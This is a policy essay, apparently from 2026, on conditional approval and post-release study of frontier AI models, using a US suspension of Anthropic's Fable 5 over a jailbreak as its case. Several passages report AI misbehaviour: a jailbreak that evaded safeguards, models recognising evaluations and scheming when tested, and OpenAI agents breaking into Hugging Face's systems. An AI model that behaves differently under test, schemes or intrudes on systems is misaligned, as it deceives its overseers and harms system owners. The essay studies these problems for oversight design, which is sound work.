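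The new classifier is the most concrete change, but it addresses one known technique. If it blocks exactly 99% of attempts and attempts are independent, a user would need 69 tries for an even chance of getting through. Anthropic says the few successful attempts don't produce enough detail to help an attacker. The 99% figure is very weak evidence of how well the classifier would block techniques that nobody has reported yet.

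None of the three reported commitments requires Anthropic to keep this classifier. The company said it would refine its classifiers over the following weeks because they were blocking routine coding work, according to Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*. Fox Business also reported that it was unclear which changes or assurances had persuaded officials. If the classifier was the reason they lifted the restrictions, the terms should have specified how well it had to work and for how long.

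### GPT-5.6 and its 20 customers

OpenAI had been showing its next model, GPT-5.6, to the government for about a month. It had thought it might need to stagger the release but did not expect the government to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). On 26 June, the day Mythos 5 partly returned, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to around 20 partners instead of the public.

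The Decoder, citing The Information, reported that the plan for a phased release came out of talks with two White House offices. Lutnick also phoned OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, after the company shared its plan with senior officials.

OpenAI described its cooperation as voluntary. It also said the process shouldn't become the long-term default, because it keeps the best tools from users and cyber defenders. The administration cleared a broad launch on 8 July, 12 days after the preview began, according to the Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*.

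GPT-5.6's release was closer to a conditional approval than Fable 5's return was. It began with a small group of vetted users, continued with more testing, and expanded after a government decision. It also did much less damage than the Fable 5 suspension, because customers hadn't yet built anything on the model. But the government did not publish what it was testing during those 12 days or what result would have kept the model from the public.

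Tech Policy Press noted that nobody had defined when the review period started, what would justify extending it, or what would happen when it ran out. It recommended a maximum period, after which the developer could release the model by default. If an understaffed regulator missed that deadline, the public would bear the risk instead of the developer.

### The clearinghouse and the unpublished framework

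The June order also directed the Treasury to form an AI cybersecurity clearinghouse by 2 July, in voluntary collaboration with AI companies and operators of critical infrastructure. Its job is to coordinate the search for software flaws, confirm that they are real, and decide which patches matter most. Anthropic promised to take part.

A clearinghouse could make release decisions much better informed, because it would be well placed to know how far along defenders are with patching. However, the order doesn't connect the clearinghouse's work to the timing of any release.

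The White House said on 3 August that it had finished the voluntary framework on time. It reviewed the framework with selected companies the next day but decided not to publish it. According to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), the framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art". Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026) reported that the framework explicitly excludes open models once developers have released them.

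Even the companies at the briefing could not scan or photograph the framework, so they essentially relied on memory. The final version also had no process for companies to report incidents publicly, according to Axios' later *Scoop* (2026). This gap was notable because OpenAI's agents had broken into Hugging Face only weeks earlier.

More than 25 organisations from the left and right asked the White House in September to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that the administration had mostly left smaller and open-source developers out of its preview, which the coalition said would entrench the biggest companies. The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, when Conner set out the questions it left open.

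There are good reasons to keep the tests secret. A developer that knew the exact tasks could train a model to score just below the threshold, and attackers might learn from the tasks which capabilities to look for. Neither risk comes from publishing the review procedure, including how long a review can last, who makes the decision and how a developer can object.

The administration turned to broader commitments in late September, when six large technology companies signed a voluntary accord on AI safety. On 4 October, Trump created a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, and gave it 120 days to make recommendations. Clayton said the group was considering mandatory incident reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). It may also consider requiring companies to report attempts to bypass their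 safeguards, according to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*.

On 3 December, officials met the accord's signatories and agreed on some deadlines. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies are to hire an external auditor by 31 December and have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. It should be easy to check whether a company has hired an auditor, unlike whether it has met most of the June commitments.

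### Was it licensing?

The right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) argued in June that the order had in practice created an involuntary licensing regime. The left-leaning Center for American Progress and the libertarian Cato Institute made similar arguments.

Some of the best evidence for this view comes from officials, whose statements make it hard to call the process voluntary. Lutnick wrote that the government had worked with Anthropic to "analyze and approve Fable 5". Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's spread if they don't follow the order's voluntary pathway. In October, the Cato Institute reported that Emil Michael, a vice chair of the new task force, had said the administration would probably use export controls again against a company that didn't "cooperate".

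The evidence about OpenAI is more mixed. The Center for American Progress argues that OpenAI accepted limits on GPT-5.6 after seeing what had happened to Anthropic. Anthropic's experience probably affected the decision, but OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the suspension, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). It might have agreed to some delay anyway.

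Export controls are also a narrower power than licensing. They stopped Fable 5 completely only because Anthropic couldn't tell American users from foreign ones. A company that could verify nationality might be able to keep serving Americans during a future suspension. The government would then need some other power, or the company's consent, to shut a model down in the United States.

The critics disagree about what was wrong. The Center for American Progress is most worried about abuse. It points to the Pentagon's long-running dispute with Anthropic, and gives the hypothetical example of a president secretly giving one political party early access to a model and denying it to the other. The government restored Anthropic's models within three weeks and also restricted a model from Anthropic's main rival, so retaliation doesn't seem to explain the whole episode. But favouritism is very hard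 to rule out when officials publish neither their standards nor their reasons.

The Center for American Progress accepts that the suspension may have been legitimate. It wants Congress to create a temporary power to restrict models, with mandatory disclosure and court review. The Cato Institute opposes FDA-style approval for AI but calls the informal system "somehow worse than a formal licensing process", because a formal regulator would have to give public reasons and allow appeals.

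The best argument for the government's approach is that it was fast. Kessler said that letters like Lutnick's don't need the same review by other departments as a licence application, and that more regulation doesn't necessarily mean more national security. If Fable 5 had been helping foreign attackers, waiting months for a hearing would have been a serious mistake. The FDA took more than seven months to withdraw Pepaxto, even with its simplified procedure.

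### What was missing from the suspension

A regulator can act quickly and still explain its decision, as the Nuclear Regulatory Commission did when it suspended Diablo Canyon's licence in 1981. The suspension took effect immediately, without a prior hearing, but the commissioners gave their reasons in writing and told the company which independent checks it needed to get the licence back. In his letter, Lutnick told Anthropic how to apply for a licence but not what to fix.

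Anthropic also said on 12 June that the government had given it only verbal evidence of the bypass. It had reviewed a report that it inferred was the basis for the order. A 90-minute deadline is of little use if the company doesn't know what the problem is. Anthropic may have known more than this suggests, since officials had been talking to it for hours and the source on the government's side said the company had dismissed the finding as isolated. A short written notice would have made clear what each side knew.

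The lack of a standard was a more serious problem. Anthropic had said at launch that it was probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to jailbreaks. If any successful jailbreak were enough to suspend a model, no model could stay on the market. Amazon's report, however, would not have been grounds for suspension if only universal jailbreaks counted. The government didn't say what standard it applied between these extremes, so other developers couldn't tell from the case which faults would get their own models suspended.

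After the suspension, Anthropic began drafting a scale for jailbreaks with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners. The draft scores each jailbreak on four questions:

1. How much does it let users do that they couldn't already do with other tools?
2. How many different kinds of attack does it help with?
3. How little effort does it take to turn the jailbreak into an attack?
4. How easily can people find or learn the technique?

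On Anthropic's account, Amazon's technique would score low on the first two questions, but it might score high on the last two, because asking a model to fix code takes little skill and many people would think of it. The proposal, as first published, doesn't explain how to combine the scores, so both sides could have used it to support their position in June. One solution is to treat the first question as a threshold, so that a jailbreak couldn't justify a suspension unless it gave users something they couldn't get elsewhere.

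Anthropic had no obvious independent official to appeal to. It could apply for a licence from the department that had imposed the restriction or negotiate with that department, and it chose to negotiate. Pepaxto's manufacturer, by contrast, could appeal to an uninvolved official. A large company with good lawyers and access to cabinet members can manage without such a procedure better than a small one can.

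The government used two common kinds of condition when it limited who could use Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 and required malicious activity to be reported. But the reported terms of Fable 5's return include no expiry date and no post-approval study. Under those terms, Anthropic didn't have to measure how often people got past the new classifier in ordinary use, and Commerce didn't have to review the model again by a set date.

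## What conditional approval schemes have been proposed for frontier AI?

The US government had no published rules to follow when it suspended Fable 5, but several writers have proposed schemes that would provide some. They explain in detail how a developer would get permission to release a model, though they are much vaguer about how it would lose that permission.

### Why drug-style approval fits AI poorly

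Carpenter and Ezell ask what makes drug approval work, and find that frontier AI may lack several of the necessary conditions.

A drug regulator can pool data from thousands of patients because they all took the same molecule. An AI model, however, can change after release, so test results for one version may not apply to the next.

Drug regulators also know roughly what to look for. Many drugs strain the liver, for example, and researchers know how to measure the damage and what it can lead to. With AI, people can name some possible harms but may not be able to say how likely they are, which economists call Knightian uncertainty. Nobody has thought of some of the other possible harms. But Carpenter and Ezell warn that being able to imagine a model ending the world doesn't by itself justify the strictest possible rule.

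A bad drug mostly harms the people who take it, but an AI model could harm people who never used it, including people in other countries. A strict regulator offers limited protection if developers can move somewhere laxer, so Carpenter and Ezell think common international rules would matter far more for AI than for drugs. The history of drug regulation is somewhat encouraging, because Europe's rules used to be laxer than America's, and Europe moved towards the American standard instead of causing America to lower it.

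Carpenter and Ezell treat the link between required tests and the power to refuse permission as the essential part of drug regulation. They point out that drug companies make more money from new products than old ones, so they want to stay on good terms with the regulator. This incentive should be at least as strong for AI companies, which release new models every few months. But it doesn't guarantee that companies finish their studies. Carpenter and Ezell cite research on drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies.

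Carpenter and Ezell suggest that governments could build up to an approval scheme gradually. America's first national drug law, in 1906, let the government remove drugs from the market but not block them beforehand. AI regulators could also start with limited powers, requiring registration and incident reports, and learn how to measure the risks before they take on the power to refuse approval. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) describes one such path. Companies would first have to notify the government before a large training run. Later they would have to submit a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the run is acceptably safe. Eventually they might need the government's permission to start the run.

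If regulators learn from experience, people may be seriously harmed before the rules improve. Congress gave the FDA the power to block unsafe drugs in 1938, after a medicine containing a chemical used as antifreeze had killed more than 100 people. Carpenter and Ezell acknowledge that the worst harms from AI might be hard to recover from, which is a reason to regulate strictly from the start.

### A scheme borrowed from aviation

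*Certified Safe*, by Cole Salvador, sets out the most detailed of these schemes. It takes most of its design from the way the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certifies new types of aircraft, and imagines a similar federal agency for AI. A model would go through five steps:

1. The company reports how much computing it plans to use for training. Models below 10²⁶ operations are normally exempt.
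2. The company applies for permission to train. It describes the model and its security, and predicts how capable the model will be at several points during training.
3. During training, the company tests partly trained versions, and the agency compares the results with the predictions. It can order a pause if the model is becoming far more capable than expected. Meanwhile, they agree on a list of requirements for release and a plan for testing each one.
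4. After training, the company runs the tests. The agency gets full access to the model and repeats a sample of them, ideally without telling the company which ones it has chosen.
5. If the model meets every requirement, the agency issues a "deployment card" that lists the permitted uses. Any other use is illegal.

The permission to train is there mainly to prevent theft, which is less of a worry with an abandoned drug on a shelf.

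The deployment card is a form of conditional approval. If a model fails a requirement, the company can change it and repeat many of the tests, or ask permission to release it in a narrower setting where that requirement doesn't apply. For example, a model that isn't safe enough for the public might still be acceptable for a company's trusted employees. The card can also require outside monitoring and an emergency shutdown procedure.

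After release, the company and the agency periodically retest the model with the latest techniques, because new software can make an old model more capable. The company also reports incidents, and the agency inspects its sites. If an inspection goes badly, the agency can fine the company or suspend or revoke its approval. *Certified Safe* covers these penalties in one sentence and spends several pages on how to get approved.

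The scheme's biggest weakness is its list of requirements. The FAA can require a plane's emergency lights to work for at least ten minutes after an emergency landing, and anyone with a stopwatch can check this. Nobody knows how to write a complete list of such requirements for a general-purpose AI model, or how to prove that a model meets them all. *Certified Safe* acknowledges both problems and says they need much more research. It suggests relying more on broad principles in the meantime, but these would give the agency more discretion and the company less certainty.

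Companies might also cheat. Volkswagen fitted 11 million cars with devices that reduced emissions during laboratory tests but not on the road. An AI company could similarly get one model approved and release another, or secretly use an unapproved model in-house. A Volkswagen employee defied his supervisors and told regulators about the devices, so *Certified Safe* recommends protecting and rewarding whistleblowers at AI companies.

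The computing threshold would need frequent changes too. Gopher, the best model of 2021 by one common test, had 280 billion parameters. By late 2023, a model with only 7 billion parameters did better on that test. A fixed threshold would miss increasingly capable models as training became more efficient. Executive Order 14409 avoids this problem by basing its threshold on what a model can do, though the threshold is secret.

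*Certified Safe* defends its choice of the FAA by noting that American commercial aviation had only two deaths from 2010 until 2024. But that count excludes the 346 people killed abroad in two crashes of the Boeing 737 MAX, which the FAA had certified. The paper also describes how Boeing persuaded the FAA to exempt the plane from a requirement and hid what it knew about unsafe systems. The FAA's record is still excellent, but the case shows how much an approval system depends on honest applicants.

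### Approving uses instead of models

The AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) concludes that FDA-style approval suits particular applications better than the general models they are built on. A tool that looks for tumours in X-rays, for instance, has a definite job and researchers can check its answers, whereas nobody can list everything that a general-purpose model might do. For general-purpose models, the report suggests borrowing from financial regulation, which deals with risks to a whole system, and at minimum requiring clear documentation, including of the training data. It takes no position on whether the United States needs a new AI regulator.

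This would be relatively easy to start, since the FDA had already approved more than 800 medical devices that use AI by May 2024. But *Certified Safe* argues that the regulators of particular uses don't have enough access to the underlying model to judge its safety. They also can't control uses that nobody submits for approval. A health regulator's approval of the X-ray tool, for example, wouldn't stop a criminal from using the same model to attack the hospital's network. Approving applications is therefore useful alongside approving models, but it is a poor replacement.

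The AI Now Institute also wants regulators to require evidence that AI products work, as the FDA does for drugs. The other proposals mostly cover safety. This is a serious omission, because a regulator that never measures a model's benefits can't tell whether they justify the risks, and will struggle to defend the approval when something goes wrong.

The institute found that the FDA has the most power just before it approves a product and significantly less once the product is on the market. The long fight over Makena fits this pattern and is another reason to set the conditions for an AI model before its release.

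### Remedies between doing nothing and a shutdown

Two proposals from the summer of 2026 respond directly to the Fable 5 suspension. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, argues that the government lacked intermediate options. He suggests matching the response to the problem:

| Problem | Response |
|---|---|
| A narrow jailbreak | A patch and monitoring |
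| Moderate help with misuse | Conditional release, narrower access and more detailed logs |
| A high-risk capability with safeguards that users can bypass | Temporary restrictions, controlled access and required fixes |
| An acute threat to national security | An emergency order, a classified review and the involvement of other agencies |

An independent agency built on CAISI would run the system. It would review each frontier model for 30 days before release and have outside evaluators check the findings. If a credible and acute threat appeared later, the agency would have 72 hours to review it and could then issue a temporary order. It would have to publish or record a written decision within 30 days. The government would carry the burden of proof throughout, and its orders would lapse if it missed a deadline.

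Three days isn't enough to evaluate a frontier model from scratch, but Rasser argues that the agency would only have to check one specific claim and could compare it with results from the pre-release review.

The scale probably wouldn't have settled the argument over Fable 5. According to Anthropic, Amazon had found a narrow jailbreak, for which the scale prescribes a patch. Officials could have replied that the jailbreak let users bypass the safeguards on a high-risk capability, which calls for temporary restrictions. The 30-day deadline wouldn't have helped much, because the models were back after 18 days. The 72-hour check would have been the main improvement. The government would have had to examine Amazon's claim before restricting the models, and Anthropic would have received written reasons.

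Rasser proposes time limits on the government's restrictions but not on its approvals. The limits protect companies from restrictions that officials impose on a hunch and never review. But if an overworked agency misses a deadline, a dangerous model can go back on sale. A European conditional authorisation, by contrast, expires unless the company applies to renew it.

In *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the centre-left think tank Third Way, Sexton (2026) proposes mandatory review before release, with early access for trusted defenders of critical infrastructure. A model that failed the review would stay off the market. Any decision to release or block a model would have a time limit and, as far as possible, be reversible.

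Sexton's proposal is the closest of these to provisional approval, but it doesn't specify how long a decision should last or what happens when it expires. A law would need separate rules for blocks and approvals, because the public gains access to a model when a block expires and loses access when an approval does.

### The case against approval

Delay is the most obvious drawback. A 30-day review would take 40% of the 75 days between Astra's release and its successor's system card. Defenders would wait longer for better tools, and some customers might turn to Chinese models, which Rasser says are cheaper and increasingly close to the frontier. Sexton acknowledges that agencies like the FDA can take years to act.

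Rasser replies that most of the review would happen while companies did the safety testing they already do. He also thinks a delay that companies can plan for is much less harmful than a sudden shutdown. *Certified Safe* proposes saving time by planning the tests during training and letting the company submit results as they arrive. These are good answers if the regulator has enough staff. Rasser says CAISI has roughly 30, and Sexton wants its budget to rise from $15 million a year to at least $100 million. Even a well-funded agency could save only a limited amount of time, because, as Carpenter and Ezell note, most of the cost of approval comes from the experiments rather than the decision.

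A more worrying objection is that officials with the power to block dangerous models could use it against companies they dislike. Critics say the officials who mishandled Fable 5 would get a permanent legal tool to do it again. Sexton accepts this as a real drawback of giving the power to CAISI, which is part of the Commerce Department.

Defenders of approval answer that the government has already taken this power without setting rules for its use. The Foundation for American Innovation complained in June 2026 that not even the administration seemed to know which safety standards would satisfy it. Rasser argues that a system in which a rival's phone call to a cabinet secretary can bring down a model is already captured by industry. The agency he proposes would have leaders with fixed terms, funding from Congress instead of company fees, published findings and court review. Fixed terms help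 only if the president can't dismiss the leaders early. Published findings and court review are probably stronger protection, because a company can use them itself without relying on officials' good character.

Other critics would regulate the company instead of the model. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes rules for developers that spend a very large amount on AI research, perhaps $1 billion a year. Regulators would not have to decide when an altered model counts as a new one. The rules would also cover risks that exist before any release, such as weak security or careless use of a model inside the company. A regulator could examine a developer's practices over several years instead of rushing to judge each product.

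This is a strong argument for supervising developers, but a careful company can still build a dangerous model, and somebody has to decide whether to release it. Supervision is also demanding. Carpenter and Ezell report that government agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners and bank regulators track hundreds or thousands of indicators for each institution every quarter. A regulator can also combine the approaches. The FAA approves both the design of a plane and the factory that builds it, and *Certified Safe* would similarly certify the data centres where companies train their models.

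*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes that the government license private bodies to set safety standards and certify developers that meet them. Certification would be voluntary, but certified developers would get protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. The private bodies could hire experts more easily than a government agency can, and update their standards faster. A president would also find it harder to pressure several private bodies than one department.

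Sexton sees the appeal of a related system of licensed private auditors, but warns that auditors who depend on AI companies for their income could approve models without proper scrutiny. The government could revoke a bad auditor's licence, but only if it noticed that the audits were bad. Voluntary certification is also limited, because a developer that loses its certificate loses its protection from lawsuits but can keep its model on sale. Bills in Congress that use private auditors rely on the commerce secretary to restrict a dangerous model, so they don't keep politics out of the decision either.

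### What the proposals leave out

Three of the proposals would require approval before a developer releases a frontier model.

| | *Certified Safe* | Sexton | Rasser |
|---|---|---|---|
| What needs approval | Large training runs, then release | Release | Release |
| Who decides | A federal AI agency | CAISI or licensed private auditors | An independent agency built on CAISI |
| Evidence | Tests agreed during training, with some repeated by the agency | An independent evaluation, including classified information | A 30-day review that outside evaluators check |
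| Conditions | Permitted uses, safeguards and security | Trusted defenders get access first | Narrower access, logging or fixes, depending on the risk |
| Expiry | None | Decisions are temporary, but for no stated period | None for approvals, but restrictions lapse if the agency misses a deadline |
| Post-approval study | Periodic tests, with no set schedule | Continuing evaluation, with no specific study | Monitoring in some cases, with no specific study |
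| After a breach or new danger | A fine, suspension or revocation | Officials can reverse the decision, but there is no set procedure | A response from the four-part scale |

None of the three makes approval depend on finishing a particular study by a particular date. *Certified Safe* comes closest with its periodic tests, but it rejects regular renewal, citing the speed of AI progress. Presumably a newer model would soon replace the old one. However, hospitals and banks may keep using an old model for years, and rapid AI progress gives attackers better tools for exploiting it.

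Rasser has the most developed response to a new danger, and only Sexton would make approvals temporary. *Certified Safe* has the best plan for gathering evidence. A legislator could combine the three proposals fairly easily by writing the date of the next required tests on the deployment card and making the approval lapse if the developer hasn't submitted the results by then.

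## What should be studied after an AI model is approved?

Most of what a regulator knows about a new AI model comes from tests that the developer runs before release. Like surrogate endpoints in drug trials, these tests only predict what will happen in real use. A good post-approval study checks whether those predictions were right.

### Benchmarks as surrogate endpoints

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks used to score a model. A regulator that worries about biological weapons can't directly measure whether a model will help someone make one, so it might look at how well the model answers questions about virology. A high score is alarming only if a beginner can learn from the model and then do the work in a laboratory.

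The first of these seems largely true. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave beginners eight sets of biology tasks to do on a computer. Those who could use AI models were about four times as accurate as those who had only the internet. They also beat experts on three of the four benchmarks with expert scores. However, the models often did better alone than with a beginner using them, so beginners didn't always get all the help the models could give.

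### Beginners in a real laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested whether beginners could do the laboratory work. In the summer of 2025, the researchers recruited 153 people with very little laboratory experience. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use only the internet.

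Over eight weeks, the participants had to work out for themselves how to do five tasks. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing virus particles, which together resemble building a virus from its genetic sequence.

Only four people with AI models (5.2%) completed all three core tasks, compared with five people without them (6.6%). The models may have helped with some individual tasks. For example, 69% of the people who had them succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55% of the others, though this difference could also be chance. Both groups said YouTube helped them more than anything else.

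The trial was much less informative than its designers had planned. They had expected 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group to finish the core tasks, and chose a sample large enough to have a 90% chance of detecting that difference. But the tasks were far harder than expected, and so few people succeeded that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. By a standard formula, a 90% chance of detecting that doubling would have required roughly 440 people in each group, almost six times as many as the trial had.

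But even a weak trial can show that a large effect is unlikely. The 95% confidence interval for the models' effect, calculated from the number of people who succeeded, extends to an increase of about 7 percentage points. The trial therefore doesn't rule out that the models doubled beginners' success rate, but an increase of 15 points looks very unlikely.

The trial cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year, according to METR (2026), a research organisation that tests AI models. That is little money for a frontier developer, but the delay matters more. Participants finished in August 2025, and the results, published in February 2026, cover models from mid-2025. Even during the trial, the AI group gained access to the newly released GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1.

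*Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026), a later analysis of the AI group's conversations and laboratory notebooks, makes the result look even more dated. The original analysis had counted 56 people as requesting the right materials for the DNA task. Only 12 completed it, which suggested that most of the others lacked practical skill. But many of the 56 had requested several DNA fragments and then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had used a combination and a method that could have worked.

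The models gave much of the bad advice, and 2026 models no longer make several of those mistakes. AI might therefore help beginners more now, but measuring how much more would require a new trial.

### Models that recognise a test

The biology benchmarks probably overstated how dangerous models were in beginners' hands, but tests of how a model behaves could make it look safer than it is. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), which examined 37 open models, points out that safety benchmarks rely on the assumption that a model behaves the same way in a test as in real use. That assumption is doubtful if the model can recognise the test.

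*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) asked 12 models to distinguish records of tests from records of real use. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Given one random record of each kind, a model that scored 0.89 would rate the test as more test-like 89% of the time. The newest models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI each did better than the same company's older ones.

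The models were asked to look for tests, so this doesn't show that they would detect one unprompted or change their behaviour if they did. Other work suggests that some models do detect tests unprompted. Li and colleagues cite a 2025 finding by Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet reasoned about being tested in up to a third of the runs in which it was scheming. They also cite work in which OpenAI's o3, after training aimed only at improving its capabilities, reasoned about how it would be assessed.

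There is also some evidence that recognising a test changes what models do. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) cites studies in which models that mentioned being tested refused more requests and got inflated safety scores. Recognising the test may not have caused the refusals, since a suspicious request could prompt both. But the paper also cites experiments in which altering models' internal representation of being tested changed how often they complied with harmful requests.

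A model that recognises a test could also behave worse, if it thinks nothing real is at stake. OpenAI's agents did real damage when they broke into Hugging Face's systems during a test, whether or not they thought the systems were real, so a developer can't assume that a test is safe.

### Four studies an approval could require

The table describes four studies for a hosted model with strong skills in hacking and biology. The numbers are invented, and a regulator would have to choose its own.

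| Study | Question | Data | Measure | Duration | Failure threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated attacks | How hard is it to get past the safeguards? | Attempts by paid outsiders using ordinary accounts | Hours of work needed to find an all-purpose jailbreak | Six months, with a new round every month | A team finds one in under 500 hours |
| Novice trial | How much does the model help beginners with dangerous laboratory work? | 320 beginners, half with the model and half with only the internet | Difference in success on harmless versions of the tasks | Nine months, including the analysis | The results can't rule out an increase of 15 percentage points |
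| Log analysis | How often does the model help with serious misuse? | Conversations that a classifier flags, and a random sample of the rest | Harmful sessions per million | Six months, with results every month | The upper estimate exceeds 20 per million |
| Incident surveillance | How often does use of the model lead to serious harm? | Reports from the developer, customers and public agencies, plus total use | Serious incidents per billion sessions | As long as the model is on sale, with results every three months | Five or more incidents at over twice the previous version's rate, or one that does $100 million of damage |

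After approval, teams should repeatedly attack the model's safeguards and record how many hours of work it takes to break them. Hours are a better measure than the share of attempts that succeed, because a real attacker can keep trying. One team should take part in every round so that the regulator can tell whether the safeguards are getting weaker, and a new team should join each time to bring new ideas. The teams should use ordinary accounts, which make it harder for the developer to treat them differently and may also make it harder for the model to recognise the test. The regulator should choose the teams, because a team that wants more work from the developer has a reason to search less thoroughly.

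The novice trial's 15-point threshold is a judgement about how much extra risk is acceptable, but forecasts can inform it. Parry, Williams and colleagues surveyed 77 forecasters and biology experts for *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*. Their median estimate was a 0.3% chance of a human-caused outbreak in 2028 that would kill at least 100,000 people or do $1 trillion of damage. If a repeat of the trial found that 25% of beginners succeeded with AI and 5% without it, their median estimate would rise to 0.7%.

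A rise of 0.4 percentage points means an expected loss of at least 400 lives or $4 billion, which a regulator can weigh against the model's benefits. This is a rough guide, because the same people had expected 27% of the AI group to succeed in the first trial, and only 5% did.

The wording of the threshold matters as much as the number. If the developer failed only when a trial found a statistically significant increase, a tiny trial would be the easiest to pass. Under the rule in the table, a tiny trial fails because it can't rule out a large increase, so the developer has a reason to pay for a bigger one. If a model really raised the success rate from 6% to 11%, a trial with 160 people in each group would have about a 90% chance of ruling out a 15-percentage-point increase.

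Participants should use the model without its safeguards, as they did in 2025. The trial then estimates how much a successful jailbreak would help a beginner, while the attack study estimates how hard the model is to jailbreak. Neither study covers experts, who may be more dangerous. METR expects trials with expert teams to be substantially harder, because experts are hard to recruit and success at new research is hard to define.

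**Log analysis.** A developer that checks only the conversations its classifier flags learns nothing about the ones the classifier misses. Suppose a model handles 100 million sessions a month and the classifier flags 10,000. Reviewers read 1,000 of these and find that 100 are seriously harmful, which implies about 1,000 among all 10,000. They also read 100,000 random sessions from the rest and find no serious harm. By the 3/*n* rule, there could still be 3,000 unflagged harmful sessions, so the upper estimate for all sessions is 4,000, or 40 per million.

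The developer fails, but it can improve its estimate by checking more unflagged sessions. If reviewers read a million of them and still find nothing, the upper estimate falls to 13 per million and the developer passes.

Reading the logs at one minute per session would take eight people about a year, so AI models would have to do most of the reading. The regulator could test these AI reviewers by secretly adding invented harmful conversations to the logs and counting how many they miss. Even a perfect reading of the logs would be limited, because an attacker can split a project between several companies' models and the logs don't show what anyone did afterwards.

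**Incident surveillance.** A count of incidents means little without a denominator, such as the total number of sessions. If one model has 12 serious incidents in six billion sessions and another has three in half a billion, the second has three times the rate. Those three incidents could still be bad luck. At the first model's rate, the second would have one incident on average and about an 8% chance of three or more. The table therefore requires at least five incidents, unless a single incident is very large.

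A developer that investigates thoroughly will find more incidents and look worse than one that doesn't, so the regulator should also collect reports from hospitals, companies and the police. It should calculate incident rates in a way that suits the product. An agent that works unattended for eight hours has far more chances to do damage than a chatbot answering one question, so for agents, incidents per million hours would be a better measure than incidents per million questions.

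### When the model changes before the study ends

Frontier models may change several times before a long study ends. Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines more than 50 benchmarks into an index of how capable models are. From February 2024 to June 2026, 17 models took the lead on this index, and the median lead lasted about seven weeks. At that pace, the lead would change five or six times during a nine-month trial.

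The index somewhat exaggerates the problem, because some of the leads were within the margin of error and customers don't switch models as soon as a better one appears. But a developer usually has newer models by the time a long study of an old one is finished. If its duty to finish the study ended when it retired the model, it could avoid bad results by replacing the model before each deadline. The duty should carry over to the replacement, with the original deadline.

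A sensible rule would apply a bad result from the study to later models until the developer shows that the problem is gone, and apply a good result only when the new model is very similar to the old one. If an old model helped beginners make a virus, a more capable one from the same developer probably would too, unless the developer had done something to prevent it. But a new model might help even if the old one didn't, as the reanalysis of the 2025 trial suggests.

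METR proposes running large trials about twice a year, each with several models, and using them to check the quicker benchmarks that developers run on every release. Medical researchers validate surrogate endpoints in essentially the same way. After enough trials, the regulator would know whether a 10-point rise on a virology benchmark means that beginners can do more in the laboratory. However, if each trial included three models, there would be only six comparisons a year, so it could take years to learn whether the benchmark is reliable.

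METR limits the idea to releases that a developer can at least partly reverse, for example by tightening safeguards after a bad result. This rules out open-weight models.

Developers could share the work. METR says most of a trial's cost is fixed and that adding another model is easy once the participants are in place, so trained staff are harder to find than money. The United Kingdom's new AI Biosecurity Lab might be a suitable place to run the trials. According to Hindustan Times' *Silicon meets DNA*, it will have £100 million from the government and up to £200 million from OpenAI and Anthropic. Since those companies could supply two-thirds of the money, they shouldn't also control how the trials are designed or whether the results are published.

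Some comparisons can be much faster. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which people were randomly given either Fable 5 or an older model, Opus 4.6, to make the same piece of software run faster. People using Fable 5 got as far in about 4.4 hours as people using Opus 4.6 did in eight. The task was harmless and the result is preliminary, but a regulator could use the same design to find out quickly whether an updated model gives users much more help than the approved one.

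A study can also test a safeguard instead of a particular model. If a developer protects three models with the same classifier, a jailbreak that defeats it on one may well work on the others. The developer could run the full six-month attack study on the classifier and a shorter one whenever it adds a model. Each new model would still need the shorter study because it may phrase a dangerous answer in a way the classifier doesn't recognise, and because a more capable model will give an attacker more help if a jailbreak gets through.

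### Which updates need a new review?

The FDA faces a similar problem with medical software that uses AI, because manufacturers want to keep improving it after approval. It lets them describe future changes in their first application, in a predetermined change control plan. If the FDA authorises the plan, they can make those changes without submitting a new application (Ropes & Gray, 2024).

A plan has three parts, according to Vecchione, in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*:

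1. a description of the changes the manufacturer intends to make;
2. the methods it will use to develop, test and introduce them;
3. an assessment of their likely effects.

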